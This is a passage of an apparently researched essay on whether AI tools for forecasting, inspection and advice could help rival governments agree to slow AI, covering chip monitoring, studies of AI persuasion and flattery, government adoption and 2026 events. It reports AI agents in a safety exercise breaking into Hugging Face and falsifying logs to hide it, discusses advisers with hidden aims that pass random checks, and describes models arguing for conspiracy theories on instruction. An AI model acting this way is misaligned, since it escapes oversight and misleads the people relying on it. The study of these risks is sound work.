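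The reader put the median amount at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a figure that an author said did not yet allow for the chance of detection. That may be a small share of the world's total, but if the chips could all work together at half speed, they would reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 22 minutes. Finding 98.5% of chips might be enough for Plan A, which only requires secret projects to fall behind, but not for a treaty meant to prevent all large training runs.

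The estimate of a decade depends on how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio applied to the next tenfold cut, a secret project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would take about 36 times as long, or 12 years for progress that took the leader four months. The ends of the confidence interval give about 4 years and 21 years. The AI Futures Project says that its team's intuitions about secret projects differed and that it remains substantially uncertain.

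Past smuggling is a reason to doubt the sales records. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites news reports that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. In September 2026, the American research group C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments totalled only about $13.4 million, but a treaty's inspectors would have to reconstruct many such routes. They would have more power than customs officers do now, since both governments would have agreed to open their records, but this would help less if one of those governments had organised the smuggling.

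A secret project could instead try to use ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model this way would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. China could hardly take over that many devices without anyone noticing. The largest successful training run spread across several sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised chips.

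Better algorithms are a more serious threat. In a discussion of the scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, so small projects would be unlikely to find such a method. Plan A is also meant to slow progress in algorithms. But if somebody did find such a method and both governments knew about it, each could run it in secret, and counting chips would no longer be good evidence that either was complying.

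The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project stays hidden and wins at less than 10% in its scenario, and concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth trying. One reader objected that China might sign the treaty and run a secret project anyway, because the treaty would slow America down even if the project failed. In the race example, China would then gain something from cheating even if it didn't win, so inspectors would need to be more likely to detect cheating in order to deter it.

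AI could help to find secret projects after they have begun. The AI Futures Project calls two future technologies possible "silver bullets": private AI audits and reliable lie detectors. With a lie detector, inspectors could ask a minister whether a secret data centre existed, without having to find it first. But a dictator could also use one to find disloyal officials. The AI Futures Project still supports developing lie detectors, provided the work is open enough to prevent one company or government from controlling them.

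### Who acts on an alarm?

People would still have to decide what an alarm meant. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. The government's monitoring system catches 75% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of honest states. If the alarm goes off, the chance the rival is cheating rises only to about 28%, so it would be reckless to restart the race immediately.

A second, independent check could help. If it caught 90% of cheats and wrongly flagged 5% of honest states, the chance that a state failing both checks had cheated would rise to about 88%. But only 67.5% of cheats would fail both, which is below the 71% needed to deter cheating. A government that accuses its rival only after both checks fail would make fewer false accusations, but the rival would have more reason to cheat.

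Reluctance to act has the same effect. If leaders respond to only 80% of correct alarms, the system has to detect 89% of cheating. If they respond to 70%, even perfect detection isn't enough. Leaders may hesitate because they have spent years defending the treaty, or because they don't want to upset a company that their economy depends on. Plan A describes several failures in which the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the warning away or underestimate the danger. An AI inspector could make a finding clearer, but leaders could always claim that somebody had manipulated it.

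Governments can settle some of this before they sign. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate with inspectors a breach, regardless of what the inspectors would have found. They also recommend that several parties approve any use of monitoring equipment to shut down computers, so that one government couldn't disable a rival's data centres by raising a false alarm.

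Kokotajlo compares the arrangement he wants to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly, even while the two countries spied on each other. They could clear up many accounting errors before anybody made an accusation. They would also hear a lot of plausible excuses, so they would need to agree in advance how long a suspicious site could stay closed to inspectors before they stopped accepting excuses.

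## Can people trust AI tools that advise and inform them?

The collective-judgement route relies on AI forecasters, mediators and inspectors, so part of the alignment problem has to be solved first. A dishonest AI adviser could leave a government more confident but worse informed. In experiments, AI has changed people's minds with false claims about as easily as with true ones, and people were bad at telling the difference. Not all developers have taken the steps they could to address this.

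### How much alignment do the tools need?

Whether people can trust an AI tool depends on how easily they can check its answers, and on what happens if they don't. A program that searches satellite images for hidden data centres needs hardly any alignment, because inspectors visit the site before anybody makes an accusation. People can check a forecast of next month's inflation within weeks. But a minister who asks an AI system whether to sign a treaty may not find out for years whether the advice was good. An AI system that enforced the treaty on its own would need something close to the alignment that supporters of this route hoped to postpone.

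Most of the tools would only need to be honest and competent on one kind of question. A tool could fall short in four main ways. It may be mistaken. It may tell its users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It may argue for whatever the company or party that operates it wants. Or it may have hidden aims that its developer put there or that arose by accident in training.

People can look for these faults by recording how often the system was right, comparing it with rival systems, or inspecting its training and instructions.

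| Fault | Track record | Comparison with rivals | Open inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Good, if the answers soon become known | Good, unless the rivals share the same mistakes | Shows the sources and reasoning, so others can check them |
| Flattery | Poor if users do the rating | Poor if all the rivals flatter; it is better to ask one system the same question from opposite sides | May show that the developer rewarded the system for pleasing users |
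| Persuasion for an operator | Poor, since every statement may be true | Good, if the rivals have different operators | Good, if outsiders can read the operator's instructions |
| Hidden aims | Poor, if the system behaves well until the stakes are high | Useful only if the rivals don't share the aim | The best hope, but the methods are immature |

Comparing AI systems' answers is less reassuring than it looks if the systems have a lot in common. Suppose three advisers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. But if one question in twenty misleads all of them, perhaps because they learned from the same flawed sources, all three will be wrong about fifty times as often.

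Hidden aims are the hardest fault to find by checking a system's answers. If a system answered one question in a thousand dishonestly and evaluators checked 500 answers at random, they would have about a 39% chance of finding a dishonest one. A system that was dishonest only about whether to give AI more power might answer every test question honestly.

### What makes an AI system persuasive?

An operator who wanted to influence the public through an AI adviser would mostly need it to produce a lot of facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and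 after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had one.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight approaches, including storytelling, moral appeals and giving plenty of evidence. Models that used evidence shifted opinion the most, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point.

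But the extra facts were less reliable. The researchers checked roughly 467,000 claims and found that 81% were accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Newer models weren't always more accurate. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, which came out more than two years earlier. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent evidence produced more of them without making it clearly more persuasive. Perhaps accuracy falls because a model that has to keep producing facts starts to run out of true ones.

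An operator wouldn't need a leading company's help, either. The researchers added a second model to a small, freely available one to pick the first model's most persuasive reply at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer.

### Could expert humans do better?

It seems that people can't trust AI tools that advise and inform them, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against several groups of people in conversations about ten British policy questions. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the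 questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | How much further AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

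The coaching didn't help debaters significantly, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written in their place.

AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups and models, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that their partner had made things up was only 0.05.

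The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to transform anyone's politics, but many people talk to the same assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs study. They also note that the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and that AI might find it harder to out-persuade a friend or family doctor.

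Given the speed result, organisers of official consultations could limit the length and speed of AI messages as a precaution. This would remove much of the advantage that comes from overwhelming people with claims.

### The same ability can correct or mislead

Supporters of the route hope to use AI's persuasive ability to spread accurate beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

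Most of those theories were old, with plenty of published evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the same approach within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants already believed a conspiracy theory about the event. Talking to the AI lowered their belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with discussing something unrelated, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts.

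After the assassination attempt on Trump, when little about the gunman was public, the AI relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how little anyone knew yet. Reminding a government of this would also be sensible in the first week of a crisis. The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Two months later, participants in the Trump study were less inclined to think the truth about a second attempt on him would stay hidden. In the follow-up to the Kirk study, the conversations slightly reduced conspiracy beliefs in general but had no clear effect on beliefs about a new attack.

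AI can also promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The ordinary version argued for the conspiracy theories just as readily and about as persuasively. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought cited a test in which AI seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. The newer experiments found no consistent advantage for true claims in how much the AI changed people's average beliefs.

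The researchers did find that developers can create one. When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points when asked to defend a theory and lowered it by 11.0 points when asked to argue against one. Sometimes it set out to defend a theory, looked for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead, and belief fell by 14 points even among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the instruction and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. Whether someone can turn an AI adviser against its users therefore depends a good deal on who built it.

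Encouragingly, correcting the AI's false claims immediately afterwards left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Arguments against a theory also changed what people said they would post on social media much more than arguments for it did.

A rule against false statements isn't enough, because a system can also mislead people with true statements by leaving out context, and checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't catch this. The essay for Forethought suggests testing whether people become better or worse at answering questions about a subject after discussing it with the AI. If they get worse, the system may be misleading them even if everything it told them was true.

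### Does flattery make people's judgement worse?

An AI adviser can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

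In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who had a flattering AI rated themselves about 25% higher for being in the right than those who had a more candid one, and were about 10% less willing to put things right. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet people trusted it more and thought its answers were better. If ministers on both sides of a treaty dispute used advisers like this, each might become more certain that the other side was to blame.

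An AI can flatter people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and somebody guesses "numbers that rise by two". An AI that offers 10, 12, 14 as another example is telling the truth, but that example fits both rules. Only a sequence such as 3, 8, 40 would reveal the mistake. People whose AI chose examples to suit their guess found the rule less often than people who saw random examples, and became more confident.

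There is also good evidence that a flattering adviser can be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But on average the conversation moved people away from that leaning and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further towards their initial leaning.

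The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with candid AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering AI with no AI. An adviser who mostly agrees with you may still mention something you hadn't thought of, but a candid one would probably help more. It may also be easier to change your mind about an investment than about whether you wronged a friend.

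Companies may have little reason to make their systems more candid. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective AI 0.5 points lower for trust and 0.8 points lower for respect than the ordinary version, on five-point scales. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought an extra-flattering version was less useful, and saw no sign that newer models were becoming more flattering. Users may be fairly content with the amount of flattery they get now. A government could avoid this problem by choosing AI advisers for accuracy instead of user satisfaction.

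It could also test for flattery directly. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 54 other models the same questions from imaginary users who leaned in opposite directions, and compared the replies. An official can do something similar by opening two conversations and pretending to hold opposite views.

Warning people about flattery might help too. In simulations reported in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who suspected that a chatbot was flattering them became convinced of something false much less often than users who didn't. But the simulated users reasoned perfectly about the evidence they received, and real people don't.

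### Should people believe a brilliant argument?

Some distrust of AI advisers would be sensible even if they were honest. Douglas points out that many groups have used very convincing arguments to get their way. So someone who hears a seemingly faultless argument for a bizarre conclusion can reasonably assume it's a swindle, even if they can't find the flaw.

Suppose 1% of the strange conclusions people hear are true, and advocates can find a convincing argument for 90% of the true ones. If they can find one for only 5% of the false ones, hearing a convincing argument raises the chance that a conclusion is true from 1% to about 15%. If AI lets advocates argue convincingly for 60% of the false ones, the chance rises only to about 1.5%. As AI gets better at arguing for any conclusion, a convincing argument becomes weaker evidence, and people are right to give it less weight.

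Voters who have learned to ignore persuasive AI would also ignore its correct warnings. This is a problem for scenarios such as Plan A, in which AI advisers persuade voters that rejecting a policy may lead to doomsday.

One of Douglas's readers replied that the tools would rarely need to argue for strange conclusions. They could show what evidence supports a claim, who has an interest in it and what the alternatives are, and leave the verdict to the user. Douglas was more sceptical, partly because complicated arguments are hard to lay out in a way that people find useful. He also thinks society may sometimes need to accept a conclusion that sounds crazy, and suggests asking how the tools could have helped in the pandemic.

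An adviser's track record partly solves the problem of trust, because voters can see how often the adviser was right without having to judge its arguments. It helps most on questions similar to those the adviser has already been tested on.

### Can any procedure be neutral?

Even a tool that gives no verdict can influence a decision through what it shows first and which question it asks. Suppose 40 out of 100 people want to race ahead with AI, 35 want a temporary pause and 25 want a permanent ban. If they are asked whether to race or slow down, slowing down wins by 60 to 40. If they are asked to choose their favourite of the three policies, racing wins. Whoever chooses the question may therefore determine the result, even though neither question is dishonest.

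Douglas makes the same point about democracy. Choices about voting systems, district boundaries and election timing sometimes plainly favour one side, even though they look technical. Campaigns also often succeed by changing what voters think an election is about. He concludes that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who claims to have built a neutral structure.

Some people will resist accurate information even from a source they have no reason to distrust. Many groups hold together partly because their members share false beliefs, and Douglas expects them to fight back against attempts to correct those beliefs. One reader suggested starting with political and scientific fads instead of a community's founding beliefs. Another thought the tools should never mark moral claims as true or false. Douglas agreed that marking them this way was a bad habit, but added that anyone who sticks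 to true statements still has a lot of freedom to exploit people's intuitions.

Designers can still make a procedure fairer without making it perfectly neutral. They could ask a question in several ways and publish all the results, or let opposing parties agree on the wording beforehand.

### How could an adviser earn trust?

Douglas thinks a key challenge is to give people compelling reasons to trust AI in limited areas first, for instance as a neutral arbitrator. Two companies might use one to settle a dispute over a delivery, where they can check the reasoning and a mistake costs a few thousand dollars. Success there wouldn't prove that the same system could safely judge a treaty violation, since higher stakes might give it a stronger reason to deceive people. But it would give both companies experience in finding and correcting the system's ordinary mistakes.

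The essay for Forethought proposes that independent evaluators publish regular reports on popular AI systems. The evaluators would estimate how many of a system's statements are true, debatable or false, and check whether it gives contradictory answers to different audiences. They would also compare its answers to similar questions when only one of them involves its developer's interests. For example, it would be suspicious if a system discussed airlines' safety records frankly but gave evasive answers about the company that made it.

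Laws might also help. The essay suggests banning companies and politicians from paying for favourable treatment from somebody else's AI. It is more cautious about a law against blatant falsehoods, because a government could use it to push its own agenda.

It also argues that people may support a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to confirm what they believe, and may oppose it once they learn that it won't. So two rival governments would probably find it easier to agree on which AI advisers to use, and how to test them, before either had received an answer it disliked.

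## Would the tools arrive in time, and who would benefit first?

AI advisers need time to build a track record, and governments may not have much time to wait. Supporters of the collective-judgement route think they can get useful tools ready some months sooner than the market would, and that those months could matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly. But having the tools early would do little good if officials were slow to use them, or if small groups with plenty of computing power used them first.

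### What could a few months change?

Forethought expects companies to build most valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, so it doesn't think anyone could bring one forward by decades. Extra effort might speed up the most profitable products by only weeks or months, but it might speed up tools that few customers would pay for by many months or even years. Even a small speedup could mean that a remedy arrives before the danger it addresses instead of after.

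Suppose a new danger is equally likely to appear at any time in the next four years, and a tool to deal with it will be ready in two. The tool has a 50% chance of coming first, and finishing it three months early raises that to about 56%. Now suppose AI is improving so fast that the danger is equally likely to appear at any time in the next year, and the tool will be ready in six months. Finishing three months early then raises the chance from 50% to 75%. Each month saved makes a bigger difference when AI improves faster, although people also have fewer months to do the work.

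In one year, Metaculus's AI team went from far behind professional forecasters to nearly level with them. An official who tried the earlier systems and gave up on them would soon have had a badly outdated view of AI forecasting.

Forethought suggests four ways to speed up a chosen tool:

- **Data and tests.** Developers can collect material that teaches an AI system a particular task, such as records of past decisions that went wrong. A good test of negotiating skill would also help, because developers would have a score to improve and AI systems could practise against it.
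- **Added software.** A program built around an existing model can get much better results from it, as Bridgewater's forecasting system does. The next model may make the program obsolete, but the work is still worthwhile if the program helps during a critical period.
- **Computing power.** As AI takes over more of the research, the people who allocate computing power will increasingly decide which tools improve fastest. Supporters could persuade AI companies or governments to reserve some of it for tools such as treaty verification.
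- **Barriers to adoption.** People may ignore a good tool because it is awkward to use, puts their confidential data at risk or comes from a company they don't trust. Better interfaces and privacy protections could be ready before the AI is.

Inventions can take a long time to come into use. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers had shown that the technology behind mRNA vaccines worked by the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

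Developers can also build a tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous ability usually takes a consensus. But some of this work could speed up the arrival of dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours concedes that making AI better at forecasting might also make it better at planning, which it regards as one of the more dangerous abilities. It thinks fact-checking tools are much safer to build. It also expects any general boost to AI progress to be tiny compared with the effect of the billions of dollars that companies already invest.

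### Do the tools need better AI?

Douglas thinks much of the work could start now, because people could get far more out of present models than they do. In the discussion of his 2025 post, he guessed that Claude 4, released that year, might well be good enough for any tool that everyone needs. The tools that need more advanced AI, such as those for international negotiation or for overseeing AI companies, have comparatively few users. If he's right, society won't have to wait for a major advance in AI and then wait again for millions of people to adopt the resulting tools. He accepts that the plan fails if AI progress becomes extremely fast.

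There is decent evidence that simple tools can be useful. Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber worked without a language model, and an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts considerably more accurate. I'm less sure that the advanced tools need only a few users. A handful of diplomats could negotiate a treaty with AI help, but a legislature may have to ratify it and voters have to tolerate it for years. In Plan A, AI advisers have to convince the public as well as the president.

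The reader who compared AI with the internet also had doubts about present models, and expected people who steer AI towards better public reasoning to have about as much effect as internet activists had, which wasn't much. The reader was more hopeful about AI that outperforms top human experts at negotiation and politics, if its developers could show that it wasn't subtly serving their interests. But AI that capable might arrive at about the same time as the dangers it was supposed to help with. Whether these tools can help in time therefore depends a lot on how much people can do with weaker models.

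The reader who had been online since the early 1990s thought language models were still like the early internet, before companies learned that anger kept people on their sites. The reader expected commercial, political and military pressures to distort AI in the same way, and saw early signs in models that lied, cheated and flattered their users.

Douglas replied that people were still very far from using everything the internet had made possible, so its record may not show its limits. He also suggested trying weaker versions of AI coordinators now, so people would be readier to adopt the better ones. That seems sensible, but it doesn't remove the pressure that spoiled the early internet.

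### How quickly do governments adopt AI?

A tool helps only once people use it, which may be long after it is ready. In the four-year example, if officials took a year to adopt the finished tool, its chance of being in use before the danger appeared would fall from 50% to 25%. That loss would be four times the gain from the three-month head start.

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) reports that the American government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI in 2025. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, but many of the regulators and diplomats who would need AI advice on a treaty work elsewhere.

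Vaintrob expects the gap to grow. Agencies have old computer systems, sensitive data, complicated purchasing rules and too few technical staff, and officials get little reward for trying something new. If AI progress speeds up, even an agency that stays the same number of months behind will fall further behind in ability.

More recent figures show faster adoption from a low base. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 federal agencies in 2025. That is 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, although clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the growth. Among the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet deployed.

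These numbers don't show whether AI is improving important decisions. Many reported uses are back-office work, and others help with benefits, medical care or law enforcement. Agencies write the lists themselves and describe their projects inconsistently, so a system that sorts forms and one that advises a minister could each count as one use.

Budgeting makes it hard for agencies to keep up with AI. Agencies begin planning a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. If the length of task that AI could handle doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold before an agency could spend the money. Special innovation funds are more flexible, but Brookings reports complaints about their demanding application process.

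Agencies also lack people who can judge what they are buying. The federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of the listings explicitly mentioned AI skills. The government began hiring more AI experts in 2024 but cut its workforce in 2025, when many of these recruits were probably still on probation and easy to dismiss.

More than 85% of the high-impact uses of AI that agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agencies managed the risks, and faster adoption could make this worse. But Vaintrob argues that going slowly now makes a reckless rush later more likely. After a crisis, agencies might install powerful systems with little testing, few suppliers to choose from and no experience of their own. She recommends steady adoption with a few strong safeguards, and teams of outside experts who could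 join the government in an emergency.

She also wants people to develop alternatives to some of the federal government's functions, in other countries or the private sector, in case the government remains largely ineffective. These might keep useful forecasts and monitoring going, but private ones couldn't sign a treaty on the government's behalf.

### Who would have the best tools?

Some technologies are fairly equal once they become common. Douglas notes that billionaires use the same phones and email services as everyone else. He worries that AI tools for judgement will be less equal, because people can increasingly get better answers by using more computing power on each question. Companies also keep many of their best models closed, so outsiders can't run their own copies.

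The forecasting results suggest that spending more doesn't always bring a large advantage. When Bridgewater averaged ten runs of its system, its forecasts became only slightly more accurate. A charity that could afford one run would therefore get forecasts nearly as accurate as those of a bank that could afford ten. A small advantage may matter more when people compete directly, as it did for the Anthropic employees whose stronger agents got better prices.

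Access to the models themselves can be much more unequal. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Such limits may be necessary for a model that can help people break into computer systems. But they can also restrict the best available source of advice to people approved by the government or the developer.

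80,000 Hours would guard against this by making decision-making tools widely available and helping important institutions use them. It also argues that few people have truly malicious intentions, so better tools should do more good than harm. That may be right on average, but it isn't enough if one successful misuse could be disastrous. If 200 groups had early access and each independently had a 1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one did would be about 87%. Wider access adds potential misusers but gives each less of an advantage over everyone else.

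### Would small groups conspire before the public could organise?

Tools for cooperation also help people cooperate against others. Douglas fears that AI may eventually let everybody coordinate, but that it will first let small groups collude. Five conspirators already know roughly what they want and can adopt a new tool in an afternoon. This is an awkward consequence of his point about timing, because if advanced tools can work with only a few users, they can help people plan a coup as well as negotiate a treaty.

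Whether a coup succeeds depends partly on whether people can find out what others will do. Suppose 80 of a country's 100 senior officers oppose a coup, but each will resist only if they expect at least half of their colleagues to resist too. If they have no safe way to learn how many others are opposed, all 80 may obey. A trusted AI mediator could ask the officers in confidence and announce that 80 are opposed. But it could also help the 20 supporters find each other without alerting the rest, and the supporters would have more reason to use it early.

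The officers' opinions would matter much less if AI did their jobs. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as governments automate their armies, intelligence services and police, there may be nobody left to refuse or delay an illegal order. The companies that supply the AI can't easily check this use, since contracts often forbid them to keep any record of it. Legislatures often lack the access or expertise to find out how the government uses the AI.

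Vaintrob wants public institutions to adopt AI faster, partly because well-equipped companies might otherwise evade oversight or gain political power. But a president's office that adopts AI faster than Congress and the courts could gain power over them in the same way. The speed of adoption across the government as a whole probably matters less than whether the institutions that restrain its leaders keep up. One of Vaintrob's examples is a system that finds signs of corruption and reports them to congressional committees.

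Better public knowledge may also make it harder to seize power. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short note that deliberately presents only the favourable side, points out that control of information has often played a part in coups and the decline of democracies. If people correctly understood their own interests, a would-be ruler would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority for taking more power. Courts and legislatures would also be more likely to resist, because they respond to public opinion.

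The note argues that much of this doesn't depend on everyone using the tools. Journalists could use AI to investigate public records, and lawyers and academics could use it to trace where a claim came from. Their work could inform people who never use the tools themselves. None of this requires a new law, so it could go ahead even if governments and AI companies became hostile to other safety measures.

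Knowledge, like deliberation, does little to protect people once a ruler can ignore them. The note accepts that a leader might act before opponents could organise, or make a deal with powerful companies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that very fast AI progress could make it harder for people to understand what is happening and protect their interests. Public knowledge should therefore help most while officers can still refuse orders and courts can still enforce their rulings. That is a good reason to give journalists, courts and opposition parties these tools early, and to be more careful with tools that help small groups make secret agreements.

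### Did AI tools help in 2026?

People in AI companies and governments took several steps towards cooperation in 2026. In a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary and didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

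One of the employees' central concerns, according to Fortune, was AI that speeds up its own improvement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, along with a belief that any company slowing down alone would be at too great a disadvantage. This resembles the race example at a 30% risk of catastrophe, where both sides know the race is a mistake but continue it. These employees were already alarmed without an AI forecaster, but they lacked a way for companies and countries to act together.

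In September, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After a summit later that week, the two governments agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent later said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

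Recent accidents had made the need for a channel fairly obvious. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The experts VOA interviewed expected a way to report incidents rather than broad rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could currently manage.

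On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and review by an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord came amid rising concern about AI safety and growing calls for regulation, to which President Trump responded with a policy of "self-policing".

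The accord has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, but it has produced some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They also said they would aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027.

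Frightening incidents, pressure from staff and ordinary politics seem enough to explain all of this. These reports don't mention an AI forecaster, mediator or inspector playing any part. That is only weak evidence that none did, since journalists had little reason to ask and officials may well have used chatbots to prepare. But the year looks more like the start of Plan A, where alarm in Washington comes before most of the tools, than like Ammann's scenario, where better tools lead to cooperation. One of Douglas's readers similarly observed that warning shots such as Mythos had alerted the American executive branch to the danger without anyone first needing to win over the public.

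The agreements create work that better tools could help with. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. AI could help officials sort through the reports and estimate how serious each incident was. But it would need better evidence than the companies' own records, which can be falsified. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified the logs to try to hide what they had done.

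## Is this the "interim quality-of-life improver" scenario?

If alarm and ordinary politics produce an agreement to delay more dangerous AI before the tools do, AI's main use might be to improve people's lives until safety research is finished. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI risk, described this possibility in 2019 and called it the "interim quality-of-life improver". It is easy to confuse with the collective-judgement route, because in both cases people stay in charge and use fairly safe AI during the delay. But Dai assumes the agreement is already in place, while supporters of the route want AI to help bring it about.

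The difference affects what people should work on now. Someone preparing for Dai's scenario could leave the treaty to diplomats and develop safe AI for medicine. Someone who believes in the collective-judgement route would want working AI tools for forecasting, mediation and inspection before any treaty exists.

### Dai's five success stories

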